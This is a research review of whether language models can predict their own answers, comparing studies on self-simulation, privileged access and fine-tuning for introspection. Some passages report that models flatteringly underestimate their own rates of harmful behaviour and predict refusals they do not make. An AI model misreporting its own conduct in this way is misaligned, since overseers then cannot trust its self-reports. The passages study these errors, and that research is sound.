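The accuracy of a constant prediction probably explains this. If a strong model changes its answer after only 5% of edits, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time, so even perfect predictions would score just five points more. For a weaker model that changes its answer after 40% of edits, the same constant prediction is right 60% of the time, which leaves up to 40 points to gain. If the strong model gets 96% of its predictions right and the weaker one 70%, their skills are 0.01 and 0.10, even though the weaker model makes more than seven times as many mistakes.

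The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Across the 18 models, Zeng and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's average skill and how often edits changed its answers. But that average covers all nine tasks, so there could still be an effect on the yes/no task alone.

Studies with other scoring methods also found little benefit from model size. Across Ezra and colleagues' three tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 50%, while the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 58%. Blandfort and Pawar scored predictions by correlation, which gives no credit for making the same prediction every time. They found that frontier models' self-reports were no more accurate than those of smaller models.

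The one exception was a test in which Ezra and colleagues had each model rank four exam questions by how hard they would be for it. The larger models ordered about 70% of the pairs correctly and the smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, a model can do this by predicting which questions are hard for everyone, and larger models may just be better at that.

### Using a prediction without stating it

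All of these tests rely on what a model says about itself, but models have learned from a lot of text in which people describe themselves, and could be imitating it. Ackerman therefore designed the Second Chance Game, in which a model never has to state a prediction but needs to make one to succeed.

Ackerman first recorded each model's answers to difficult science and factual questions. In the game, the model sees one of these questions again, with a message that its earlier answer was incorrect and that it should choose a different one. The message is the same whether or not the earlier answer was incorrect, and the prompt does not reveal that answer. A model that can predict its earlier answer can avoid repeating it.

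A model may also change its answer just because the prompt is different. To measure this, Ackerman ran a neutral version in which the message says that the earlier response was lost in transmission and asks the model to choose again. The score is

(change rate in the game − change rate in the neutral version) / (1 − change rate in the neutral version)

For example, a model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 50% after being told it was wrong scores (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.375, where 1 is a perfect score.

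Many of the 17 models, especially the newer and larger ones, changed their answers significantly more often in the game than in the neutral version. They could have done this without anticipating their answers, so Ackerman checked three other strategies, using multiple-choice questions and 12 models that return token probabilities (with reasoning on and off counted separately):

- Choosing at random. On questions that the model first got wrong, its new answers would then be right only as often as chance. Nearly all the models did better than that.
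- Choosing an implausible option. The model would then have no reason to favour the option it had ranked second the first time. Most models did favour it, but for several Ackerman could not rule this strategy out.
- Adding randomness. The model's probabilities would then be spread more evenly over the options than before. This happened with several models, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both sets of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with reasoning off, passed on one.

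The effect was modest even for the most successful models, which changed their answers at most half as much as they should have. A random guess among four options would differ from the earlier answer 75% of the time, and every model changed its answer much less often than that. The models were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure of. If they were simulating their earlier answer and then avoiding it, the answers they were sure of should have been the easiest to avoid.

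A model can state a prediction of its own answer without using it, as Grok 3 did. In another of Ackerman's games, a model may pass a question to a teammate, and Grok 3 sometimes volunteered what it would have answered. On short factual questions, this often matched its original answer. But on the same set of questions, Grok 3 did not change its answers more often when told they were wrong.

The game would need changes to work with yes/no items. With only two options, the second choice is the only alternative, so the check for implausible options no longer works. Telling a model that its opinion about hot dogs was incorrect also makes little sense. A tester could instead ask for the opposite of the model's earlier answer, and use the same neutral message as a control.

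### Questions of opinion

No published study appears to have compared models' answers to plain yes/no questions of taste or opinion with predictions made in separate conversations. The closest test is the ethical-dilemma task in *Me, Myself, and π*, in which a model predicts the probabilities it would assign to two actions after step-by-step reasoning. The task uses 196 generated dilemmas, selected because three language models disagreed about them, so they resemble contested items.

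Ten models scored between 54% (Hermes 4 405B) and 70% (Llama 3.3 70B) on this task. There is no constant prediction for comparison, so it is hard to tell how good these scores are. The more informative result is for GPT-5.2, whose predictions were much closer to its reasoned answers than its immediate answers were. The measure of closeness was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for reasoned probabilities p and predicted probabilities q is

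KL = Σ p × ln(p/q)

with the sum taken over the two actions. Lower values are better, and the measure heavily penalises confident errors. Suppose a model's reasoned probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and its immediate answer gives 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence is 0.78. A prediction of 0.5 for each action, which contains no information about the dilemma, has a divergence of only 0.08. GPT-5.2's predictions may therefore have been closer partly because they were less extreme, and not because the model foresaw where its reasoning would lead.

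Blandfort and Pawar found that models predict their own behaviour better when they see the exact questions. Across nine evaluations, the average correlation between predicted and measured rates rose from 0.04 with only a description of the situation to 0.24 with the questions. Even then, the typical result was only about a quarter of the noise ceiling. Some of the evaluations were long tasks with tools, for which the model saw only the opening situation.

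Plain yes/no items should be easier than most of these tasks. A model has to work out two answers and compare them to predict the effect of an edit, and it has to foresee a chain of reasoning to predict its view of a dilemma. For the hot dog question, it has to predict only one word, which it can get by answering the question. A model could therefore do poorly on the harder tasks and still do well on a bank of yes/no items.

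Models' tendency to predict that they will behave more respectably than they do could still carry over to yes/no questions. GPT-5.5 predicted the careful answer instead of its usual one, and the models that Ezra and colleagues tested predicted refusals that didn't happen. Given only a description, Blandfort and Pawar's models also underestimated their rates of harmful behaviour, by 19 percentage points on average. A model might similarly predict that it would decline to take sides on a contested item such as "Is it wrong to eat meat?", then answer yes or no when asked. This error should be less common on low-stakes items such as the hot dog question, where neither answer is obviously more respectable.

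## Does a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

A model can predict its own answers accurately just by knowing how people or AI assistants usually answer. To test for self-knowledge, the tester therefore has to compare the model's predictions with an outsider's.

A model's advantage in predicting itself depends heavily on the items. Suppose models A and B have the same usual answer to 85 of 100 items, and each can work out its own usual answer correctly 95% of the time. A is then right about itself on 95% of items. If B predicts A's answers by working out its own, it is right on 81.5%. The whole gap comes from the 15 items on which the models differ, where A gets 95% right and B gets 5%. If they differed on only three items, B would be right on 92.3%, and A's advantage would shrink from 13.5 points to 2.7, even though A would still predict itself with 95% accuracy.

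### Privileged access

Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of knowing one's own mind that nobody else has. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) give the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching yourself but other people have to infer from your face, your words or a medical measurement. The paper proposes a strict version for language models, which requires that an observer with only the model's input and output texts can't reliably work out a fact about the model, and that the model can because its internal states encode that fact.

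Models that seem to know themselves often have no advantage over an outsider. In 2025, Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model could infer its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald then varied the kind of sentence. According to Aoki and colleagues, a model generally reported a high temperature when it had to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it had to write a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. The reports followed the style of the text, so a different model that read the same prompt and sentence could guess the temperature just as well.

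An outsider may be able to predict even a fact that researchers compute from a model's activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues showed a model example sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then had it label new sentences. *Can LLMs Introspect?* repeated this with a simple classifier that saw only the representations of the words before the network had processed them. The classifier matched or beat the model. In another version, the researchers shuffled the labels used to choose the activation pattern, so that the pattern no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label.

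The comparison also depends on what the outsider is allowed to see. An outsider who sees only a yes/no question has little to go on, but one who can ask the model the question twenty times will know its yes rate quite well, probably better than the model could state it. A claim of privileged access is therefore always relative to a particular outsider and the information it has. In the comparisons below, the outsiders never see the model's measured answers to the items they are predicting.

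### A near twin as the outsider

Song and colleagues argue that it proves little if a model predicts itself better than just any other model can. Two measurements of the same model tend to agree because they come from the same network and training data. An advantage over an outsider is more convincing the more similar the outsider is to the model. The 21 open models they tested, from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, therefore included versions of OLMo 2 that differ only in the random numbers from which training started.

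Their two measurements, the sentence probabilities and the model's choice when asked, each produce a score. The direct preference is the score from the probabilities:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The prompted preference is the same difference, but for the replies "1" and "2", which stand for the two sentences, averaged over both sentence orders. The study then correlates model A's prompted preferences with model B's direct preferences for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. If models have privileged access, A's prompted preferences should match A's own direct preferences better than its twin's.

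The grammar experiment started with 1,048 sentence pairs. The researchers kept the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because an outsider can't do worse than the model itself when every model gives the same answer. The correlations between prompted and direct preferences were small, never exceeding 0.25. A model's prompted preferences matched its own direct preferences no better than those of its twin, its base or chat version, or other models in its family. Only unrelated models did significantly worse, with correlations 0.03 lower. When the researchers controlled for how similar the two models' direct preferences were, unrelated models instead scored 0.05 higher than the model itself.

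A second experiment used a simpler task, choosing which of two words better continues a text. It had 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The nonsense and random strings have no right answer, so two models can't agree on them just by both being correct. The result was the same on all four sets.

This is a careful null result, but it has limited bearing on yes/no self-prediction. A prompt such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" is a question about English, not about the model, so a model that treated it that way answered correctly as instructed. The direct preference is also not a reply to a question. It compares the probabilities of two whole sentences, while a yes/no test compares two replies to nearly identical prompts. The near twins' direct preferences were so similar that a model's match with its twin did not differ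 significantly from its match with itself (p = 0.27), which left very little for privileged access to add. The comparison with less similar members of the same family avoids this problem, and it also showed no advantage.

### Other models as the outsider

*Me, Myself, and π* got the opposite result. Besides the ethical dilemmas, its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has three kinds of task, in which a model predicts an early word of its own reply, identifies which of several similar prompts led to a text it wrote, or guesses a secret word from ten clues written by another copy of itself. The researchers compared each model's score at predicting itself with other models' scores at predicting it. Models did better on themselves, with p = 0.021, which means that a difference this large would arise about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage. Even Qwen3 235B, which was the worst at predicting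 itself, did so better than the other models predicted it.

The other models attempted the same tasks, so the advantage can't come from the items being easy for everyone. But the study doesn't control for similarity between models, so the arithmetic with A and B applies in full. If each model just works out its own reply and reports it, every model will look better at predicting itself, by an amount that depends on how much the replies differ. In the game with clues, two copies of one model will also share word associations, which could help the second copy without either representing anything about the other.

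It is also not quite clear which models served as the outsiders. The text describes an average over all the other models, but the chart's caption describes an average of the best-scoring ones, which would be a tougher comparison. The prompts listed for the benchmark are about what "you" will output and don't name any other model. If the other models received the same wording, they were predicting themselves, and the researchers then scored those predictions against a different model's behaviour. In that case, even a model that could predict GPT-4o's output well would have had no chance to do so.

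The choice of dilemmas also favours a large advantage. The researchers crossed six moral conflicts (such as loyalty against truth) with five relationships, five settings and five complications, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write one dilemma for each of the 750 combinations. Three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, then gave probabilities for the two possible actions, five times each. With P, Q and R as the three models' average probabilities and M as the average of all three, the measure of disagreement was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

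JSD = ⅓ KL(P‖M) + ⅓ KL(Q‖M) + ⅓ KL(R‖M)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. Only dilemmas with a JSD above 0.2 were kept, which left 196. This threshold is strict. With natural logarithms, three judges who give one action probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have a JSD of about 0.25, but probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give only 0.13, so that dilemma would be excluded.

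Filtering for disagreement makes sense in a test of self-knowledge, but two of the three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were also among the models tested. The filter therefore selected dilemmas on which some of the tested models were already known to differ, so a model's advantage over an outsider in predicting its own answers will be larger on these dilemmas than on an ordinary set of questions.

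### AI assistants in general as the outsider

Blandfort and Pawar tried the widest range of outsiders. They tested nine models, three of them at two reasoning settings, which makes twelve entries. Across nine evaluations, they correlated predicted with measured rates for groups of test cases:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
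| The model itself, after reading its own past rates | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after reading the same past rates | 0.28 |
| The model itself, shown the exact items | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the exact items and asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves from the exact items, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged (the cross-model mean) | 0.53 |

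A model shown the exact items predicted its own behaviour no better when the question was about itself than when it was about AI agents in general. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 has a 95% interval of −0.10 to +0.03. Because this includes zero, the question about AI agents in general isn't clearly better, but any advantage from asking about "you" is probably small.

The 0.35 for other models' self-predictions is weaker evidence against a self-advantage than it looks, because it comes from an average over several models, and averaging cancels out some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison scores each model's predictions against its own behaviour and against the other models' behaviour. The average correlation was 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the others', a self-advantage of only 0.02.

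Records of past behaviour also didn't help models predict themselves any better than they helped them predict other models. In a side experiment, six models each read the record of every model in the group, including their own, and predicted how that model would behave in other situations. The average correlation was 0.24 when models read their own records and 0.25 when they read the others'.

The cross-model mean is a different sort of comparison. Blandfort and Pawar don't treat 0.53 as a score that self-prediction has to beat, because the mean uses actual measurements and a model's self-prediction doesn't. They use it to estimate how much there is to know about a particular model. If r is the correlation between a model's rates and the cross-model mean, and c is the noise ceiling, then

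model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

For instance, with r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the share is 1 − 0.44, or 56% of the predictable variation. For accuracy in different school subjects, the share was only about 4%, because models find the same subjects hard. A failure to find self-knowledge there is therefore almost no evidence that models lack it. On a test in which the model acts as an airline's service agent and a customer pushes it to break the rules, the share was about 97%. That left a lot for a model to know about itself, but its own predictions reached a correlation of only 0.11. This result is still ambiguous, because the model saw only the start of the conversation.

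Predictions from the exact items still add a little once the cross-model mean is held constant, with a partial correlation of 0.12. Most of this gain comes from two evaluations. One measures how often a model gives up a correct answer under pushback. The other, DiscrimEval, is the closest thing in the study to a bank of yes/no items. It asks for decisions about loans, jobs or parole, and measures how a model's yes rate changes with the applicant's age, sex and race. On DiscrimEval, the question about "you" and the question about AI agents in general both scored 0.26, so the small extra signal is hard to attribute to self-knowledge. A model may instead interpret the items in a useful way that the other models don't share.

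#### What the word "you" changes

Asking models about "you" rather than AI agents in general changed their answers, mostly in a flattering direction. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they had the exact items. For accuracy on school questions, models with only a description gave rates 7 points higher for themselves, so a habit of giving lower numbers when asked about themselves doesn't fully explain the results.

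The wording of the question seems to affect how a model replies. When asked what it would do, a model tends to state a policy ("I would not") and give a rate of exactly zero, whereas it estimates a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. In a further test with six models, 27% of paired items had a zero for "you" and a higher number for the generic agent, while only 3% had the reverse.

A model's flattering answer about itself is sometimes more accurate than its answer about AI agents in general. In an exam where a wrong option earned more points than the right one, models given only a description underestimated their own rate of choosing the wrong option by 2 percentage points on average, but overestimated the rate for AI agents in general by 31. Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general when nobody can measure the behaviour directly, and over all the evaluations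 that question gives less biased answers. A tester would still want to check it on some items whose measured answers are known.

### Giving the self-description to another model

A model that knows its own preferences might be able to describe them well enough for someone else to use. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) tested this with ten models in *The Quine Test*. Each model wrote a description of itself, which another model then used as its instructions while making 110 choices between two short options. One item offers a choice between "a memorable rounded figure for the headline" and "the exact awkward figure with its decimals intact". The researchers had selected items on which models differed from one another but answered consistently.

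The similarity score is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between two models' choices. It is 1 if the two models choose with the same probabilities on every item, and 0 if they always make opposite choices with certainty. A model compared with a second run of itself scored 0.979. Two different models scored about 0.89 before either had read anything about the other.

The descriptions didn't make readers more similar to authors. With descriptions of about 500 words, average similarity fell from 0.892 to 0.875. Varying the length from 100 to 2,000 words made no real difference, and neither did telling the author what the text was for or telling the reader to answer as the entity described. For every version placed in the reader's system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation), the data rule out an average gain of more than 0.01. Readers changed their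 choices more than they did after reading unrelated prose of the same length, but most of the change was not towards the author, and in 15 of 20 pairs the reader ended up further away.

Two controls show that the method can work. In the first, the instructions listed the author's recorded answers to all 110 items, and similarity in the first group of three models rose from 0.863 to 0.960. In the second, Babu and colleagues gave a model explicit preferences to follow, such as caution and deference to consensus, and had it describe itself while following them. That description raised another model's similarity to it by 0.185, nearly as much as the original instructions did (0.198). Descriptions of the models' ordinary preferences had no detectable effect on the same items. So models can act on a description of preferences, and can write a usable one when they have been given those preferences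 explicitly.

The study also directly compared a model with an outsider. Both wrote a description from the same list of the model's past choices, and the model wasn't told that the list was its own. When the model then followed each description, its own gave a similarity of 0.781 and the outsider's gave 0.771, a difference well within the noise. A repeat with more stable source questions gave 0.852 and 0.846.

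These results don't show that models can't predict their individual answers. A description has to compress many choices into general statements, and the reader has to apply those statements to new questions. Babu and colleagues point out that a description may be accurate and still fail to reproduce the behaviour. A model might correctly predict all 110 of its answers, one at a time, and still write an essay about its values that doesn't help a reader predict them. The list in the successful control came from measured answers, so the obvious next experiment is to replace it with the model's own predictions.

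### Why the results differ

| Study | What the model has to get right | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Which of two sentences or words it finds more probable | Other models, including near twins | No advantage |
| *Me, Myself, and π* | Its early words, its view of a dilemma, the source of a text, a word from its clues | Other models | Advantage, p = 0.021 |
| Blandfort and Pawar | How often it does something across groups of cases | Other models, and AI agents in general | Advantage of 0.02 at most |
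| Babu and colleagues | A description that lets another model copy its choices | The same reader without the description | No gain |

The only positive result comes from the study whose tasks mostly concern a single reply or choice. Blandfort and Pawar suggest why these should be easier to predict. The processing that produces one answer can also be used to predict it, but a rate over many situations isn't present in any one run of the network. A model could report such a rate only if it had stored it as a fact about itself, which ordinary training doesn't encourage.

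That can't be the full explanation, because their models also made one prediction per item when shown the exact items. The researchers then averaged up to 20 of these predictions before scoring, which could hide real self-knowledge. For example, two models may give in to pushback on different history questions but equally often in history overall. A model that could predict exactly which questions it would give in on would then score no better for it. Many of the predicted events were also more complicated than a single word, such as changing an answer after a user objects.

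The result depends on the choice of outsider as much as on the task. Model A's advantage of 13.5 points over model B would shrink to 1.8 against a near twin that shares 98 of its 100 usual answers, which is far too small to detect with a hundred items. Two studies of model A could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether it has privileged access if they compared it with different outsiders.

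Agreement between models has a similar effect. The dilemmas in *Me, Myself, and π* were selected for strong disagreement, while Song and colleagues kept any sentence pair on which even one model in twenty dissented, so many of their items will have had a large majority on one side. For a yes/no bank, the most useful measure is probably accuracy on items where the model's usual answer differs from the outsider's. An overall score combines those items with a much larger number on which both will do about equally well.

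If models predict their plain yes/no answers by self-simulation, they should do better than an outsider on questions the outsider would answer differently, and equally well on the rest. All four results above fit this reasonably well, although none of the studies had models predict plain yes/no answers.

### Does self-simulation count as self-knowledge?

Researchers disagree about whether a model shows any knowledge of itself when it uses self-simulation to beat every outsider on the items where they differ.

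*Can LLMs Introspect?* sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access. The paper accepts that self-simulation meets this condition, because an outsider can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt. The second is second-order computation, which means the report has to come from an internal state that represents something about another internal state, for example "my answer was produced by guessing". Self-simulation doesn't require this. The model works out an answer about hot dogs in the ordinary way and reports it, without needing to represent the fact that it is the one answering.

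Every computer program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. Similarly, every language model uses its internal states in the first way, including when it judges whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. The accuracy of a report doesn't show which kind of process produced it. A crude rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large could be right nearly every time without monitoring anything in the reflective sense.

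One argument for counting self-simulation as self-knowledge is that people do something similar. Someone asked whether they believe it will rain tomorrow usually thinks about the weather, not about their own mind, and then says what they believe. The philosopher Alex Byrne defends this procedure as a real source of self-knowledge. If it is good enough for people, it seems unfair to require a model to have an inner monitor. Self-simulation is also reliable because the model working out the answer is the same one whose answer is being predicted, while another model that follows the same steps can get a different one. The model may also have to reason about the simulated answer, for example to say whether it would have three letters. *Can LLMs Introspect?* concedes that some views of introspection accept self-simulation and are easier for models to satisfy, but it criticizes the stronger claim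 that models can inspect their own hidden states.

The case against a self-prediction advantage is strongest on plain yes/no items, where a model can ignore the words "if you were asked" and just answer the question. It would then give the same reply whichever model the question was about. There is some evidence that models behave this way. Blandfort and Pawar showed models exact test questions and asked how another model, identified by name, would do on them. On school questions, the predictions matched the predicting model's own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). If a model gives its own answer even when asked about another model, giving that answer when asked about itself is little evidence of self-knowledge.

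Another objection concerns computation. In their paper on sampling temperature, Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald require a model's self-report to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with no more computation, and they let the third party query the model. For a yes/no item, the third party can just send the question, which takes no more computation than asking for a prediction and gives the real answer instead of a simulated one. Self-simulation of one-word answers could therefore never meet this standard, however accurate it was.

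Studying the network's internals provides limited evidence on this question. *Me, Myself, and π* examined how Qwen3 32B processes a dilemma when asked to predict the choice it would make after reasoning. The model spread its attention (the weight it gives to different parts of the prompt) more widely over the text than when it answered immediately. Copying that pattern into the immediate-answer run produced about 24% of the shift between the two answers. The paper suggests that the wider spread leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, much as reasoning would. If so, the model improves its prediction by analyzing the dilemma better, without examining itself.

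Much of this argument is about what "self-knowledge" should mean, which no experiment will settle. But yes/no items can separate a model that only answers the question from one that distinguishes its own answer from others'. Take an assistant that usually says a hot dog is a sandwich when most assistants say it isn't. The tester asks it, in separate conversations, what it would say and what AI assistants in general would say. If it replies "yes" both times, simulation is enough to explain both replies. If it replies "yes" for itself and "no" for the others, and is right in this way over many items, it must be combining its own answer with some knowledge of how it differs from the rest. By the standard of *Can LLMs Introspect?*, this would still not prove introspection, because the evidence is only behavioural, but it is more than any of these studies has found in a model without special training.

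## Can a model be trained to predict its own answers?

Training makes models much better at predicting their own short replies. It's less clear whether the training gives them any knowledge of themselves, partly because it also changes the answers they are learning to predict.

Most of this work follows Binder and colleagues, who released *Looking Inward* in October 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They used fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with the desired reply, and the training adjusts the network to make that reply more likely.

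### Learning from recorded replies

Binder and colleagues first gave a model ordinary prompts and recorded its replies. For instance, when they asked for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji", the model replied "Togo". They turned this into a training example that asked what the second character of the model's reply to that prompt would be, with "o" as the correct answer.

Asking for the second character, without written reasoning, kept the model from succeeding just by responding to the prompt as usual.

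Each model trained on about 30,000 such examples. The prompts came from six sources, including Wikipedia sentences, lists of colours and business dilemmas. The test used six other sources, such as lists of animals and dilemmas about self-preservation, but asked about the same properties. The average accuracy on the new sources was:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% |
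| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3% | 37.3% |

Before training, the models did about as well as a constant prediction, but much of this weakness came from refusals, so the table overstates how much the models learned about their own replies. Untrained models refused about half of the prediction questions, sometimes explaining that a language model can't predict what it would have said, and the researchers counted every refusal as an error. If Llama answered half the questions and scored 26.4% overall, it was right on about 53% of those it answered, which is higher than its average after training. Training probably didn't make its predictions worse, since it may have answered mainly the easier questions before training.

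Three of the properties have yes/no answers, which makes them the closest to the hot dog question:

| Question about the reply | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it start with a vowel? | 64% → 74% | 51% → 64% | 42% → 74% |
| Would it show a certain attitude, such as seeking wealth? | 78% → 87% | 60% → 73% | 39% → 62% |
| Would it be one of certain options? | 78% → 92% | 85% → 89% | 71% → 87% |

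These scores are higher partly because always predicting the more common answer gets at least half of yes/no questions right. GPT-3.5's starting scores of 42% and 39% are below the 50% expected from random guessing, probably because of the refusals.

### Training an outsider on the same replies

A model could improve at this task by learning general patterns, such as which countries often appear in these lists. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the first model's replies, with the same number and mix of examples. If such patterns were all there was to learn, the second model should have predicted the first model's answers as well as the first model did.

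| Model being predicted | Its own accuracy | The outsider's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-3.5 also predicted itself better than the other models did, but only by 0.8 percentage points. The comparison between Llama and GPT-4o is the most useful because each model also predicted the other. Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model, so a difference in general ability can't explain why each model was better at predicting itself.

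The outside models seem to have had enough training data. In a separate run, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The word "you" in the questions didn't confuse them much either. When the researchers replaced it with "another model", GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%. But none of the outside models was nearly identical to its target, unlike those that Song and colleagues used, and a more similar model would probably have predicted more accurately.

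The trained models could also partly predict how often they would give less likely replies. The training examples contained only each model's reply at temperature zero, so they didn't show how often it would reply differently. Binder and colleagues then sampled 20 replies and 20 predictions for each prompt and compared the probabilities. For the second character of an animal name, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities was 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 afterwards. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's replies, had a gap of 21.3 points. Llama had no clear advantage of this kind on the attitude and option questions, which are more relevant to yes/no items, but GPT-4o did.

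### Changing the replies afterwards

A model might predict its own answers well by memorising how it used to reply. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no prediction questions included. This changed GPT-4o's replies to other prompts as well, and the researchers checked whether its predictions had changed to match.

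On prompts where the reply had changed, the predictions matched the new reply 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. The difference was larger for questions about attitudes (76% to 24%) and options (66% to 34%). The last two pairs add up to 100% because a yes/no prediction that doesn't match the old answer must match the new one.

If most answers had changed from no to yes, a model could have got the same result just by predicting yes more often. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the comparison on a selection of prompts where the most common reply was equally common before and after the change. The predictions still matched the new replies better. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones.

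This is good evidence that the models weren't relying on a memorised record. It also fits self-simulation well, since the changed network produces both the reply and the prediction. But the models began to lose the ability when the researchers used many more than 1,000 of Claude's replies.

### Longer replies and broader questions

Training helped very little with predicting anything beyond the start of a reply. GPT-4o predicted its first word correctly 61.6% of the time, its second word 15.1% and its third 8.6%. As with the film reviews, the models generally did no better at predicting a reply's length or the name of a story's main character than they would have by always making the same guess.

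On some questions, models learned to predict themselves but had no advantage over an outsider. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer if the user replied, "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for always making the same prediction. But GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

The training didn't produce broader self-knowledge either. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, GPT-4o scored 0.47 before the training and 0.48 after. A control version, trained on similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt, scored 0.49. The only clear improvement was on Predict Tokens, the task most like the training, where the score rose from 0.26 to 0.41.

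Blandfort and Pawar later found the same pattern in newer models. They trained four of them on 30,000 questions about single replies, then tested them on kinds of prompts left out of the training:

| Model | Constant prediction | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 46% | 74% |
| Qwen3 30B | 43% | 34% | 70% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% | 53% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38% | 62% | 71% |

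After training, the models' descriptions of how they behave across many situations hardly improved. For Llama, the average correlation between described and measured rates rose from 0.18 to 0.19. A model trained to predict its single answers well may therefore still describe its general tendencies poorly. The experiment didn't include other models trained on the same replies, so it shows that models can learn to predict their own answers, but not that they have an advantage over other models in doing so.

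### Learning to ignore "if you were asked"

The main objection to *Looking Inward* is that the training may only have taught the models to ignore the hypothetical. A model could learn to treat "If you were asked for the next country, what would be the second letter of your response?" as "What is the second letter of the next country?" It would then choose a country and give its second letter. Another model doing the same would be wrong whenever it would have chosen a different country. This could also explain the weak results before training, when the models responded to the hypothetical by refusing or guessing what an assistant might say.

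Binder and colleagues' models did more than repeat a reply. When the reply is "Togo", the prediction is "o", so the model has to get from one to the other without writing anything down. Other models also failed to learn the same facts from thousands of examples. By the paper's definition, a model introspects if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model, given the same training data, does not report. The definition does not specify how the model gets the fact, but the researchers suggest that it simulates itself.

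The reply is right that the task takes more than repetition, but the extra step isn't about the model. "What is the second letter of the capital of France?" also takes two steps, and answering it isn't introspection. The other experiments don't settle the matter either. Suppose a model ignores the hypothetical, picks a country with its usual odds, and takes the second letter. Its predictions will change automatically when its replies change, and their probabilities will be roughly right. The experiments do establish that a model can report facts about its replies that an outsider struggles to learn from examples. Whether that counts as introspection depends mostly on the definition.

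The objection is stronger for plain yes/no items because they have no extra step. High scores after training might mean only that the model now answers the plain and hypothetical versions of a question consistently. Its predictions would then be reliable, but the scores would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

A better training set would mix questions about the model with questions about another, named model, using items the two answer differently. A model that ignored whose answer it was asked to predict would then get one of the two predictions wrong on every item. None of the training studies described here did this, and none trained models to predict their answers to single, plain yes/no items.

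### Rewarding correct predictions

Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own predictions, each prediction receives a reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. A reply in the right format earned 0.5, and a correct prediction earned up to 1 more.

One of the researchers' main questions was whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's answer. They needed many edits that changed the answer and many that didn't, so that a model couldn't earn most of the reward by always predicting "no change". They took prompts from about 100 public datasets, excluding the four in their benchmark, and had a helper model propose edits meant to either change the answer or preserve it. The model being trained then answered the original and edited prompts several times each, and the researchers used its answers to determine the correct label.

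When an edit didn't have the intended effect, the helper model received the result and tried another edit. The researchers dropped prompts where no edit worked and removed some examples with the more common label. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left the two labels split 42.5% to 57.5%. Each kind of prediction had between 1,088 and 1,275 examples. The researchers repeated the process for every model, because an edit that changes one model's answer may not change another's.

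Training on all the kinds of prediction together raised the average skill of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, and helped a smaller and a larger version of Qwen3. Training also rewarded readable replies, so better predictions may not account for the whole gain.

Training Llama on one kind of prediction often improved its performance on others, though unevenly. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data transferred poorly to question types it hadn't been trained on, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards didn't fix this.

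In a harder test of transfer, Zeng and colleagues trained the models only on long conversations. The models had to predict how a judge would score their later behaviour, from 1 to 10, if someone edited an earlier part of the conversation. This training raised the benchmark scores of Llama and GPT-OSS but lowered Qwen's. The researchers judged this kind of transfer weaker and less reliable than the benefit of training directly on the shorter tasks.

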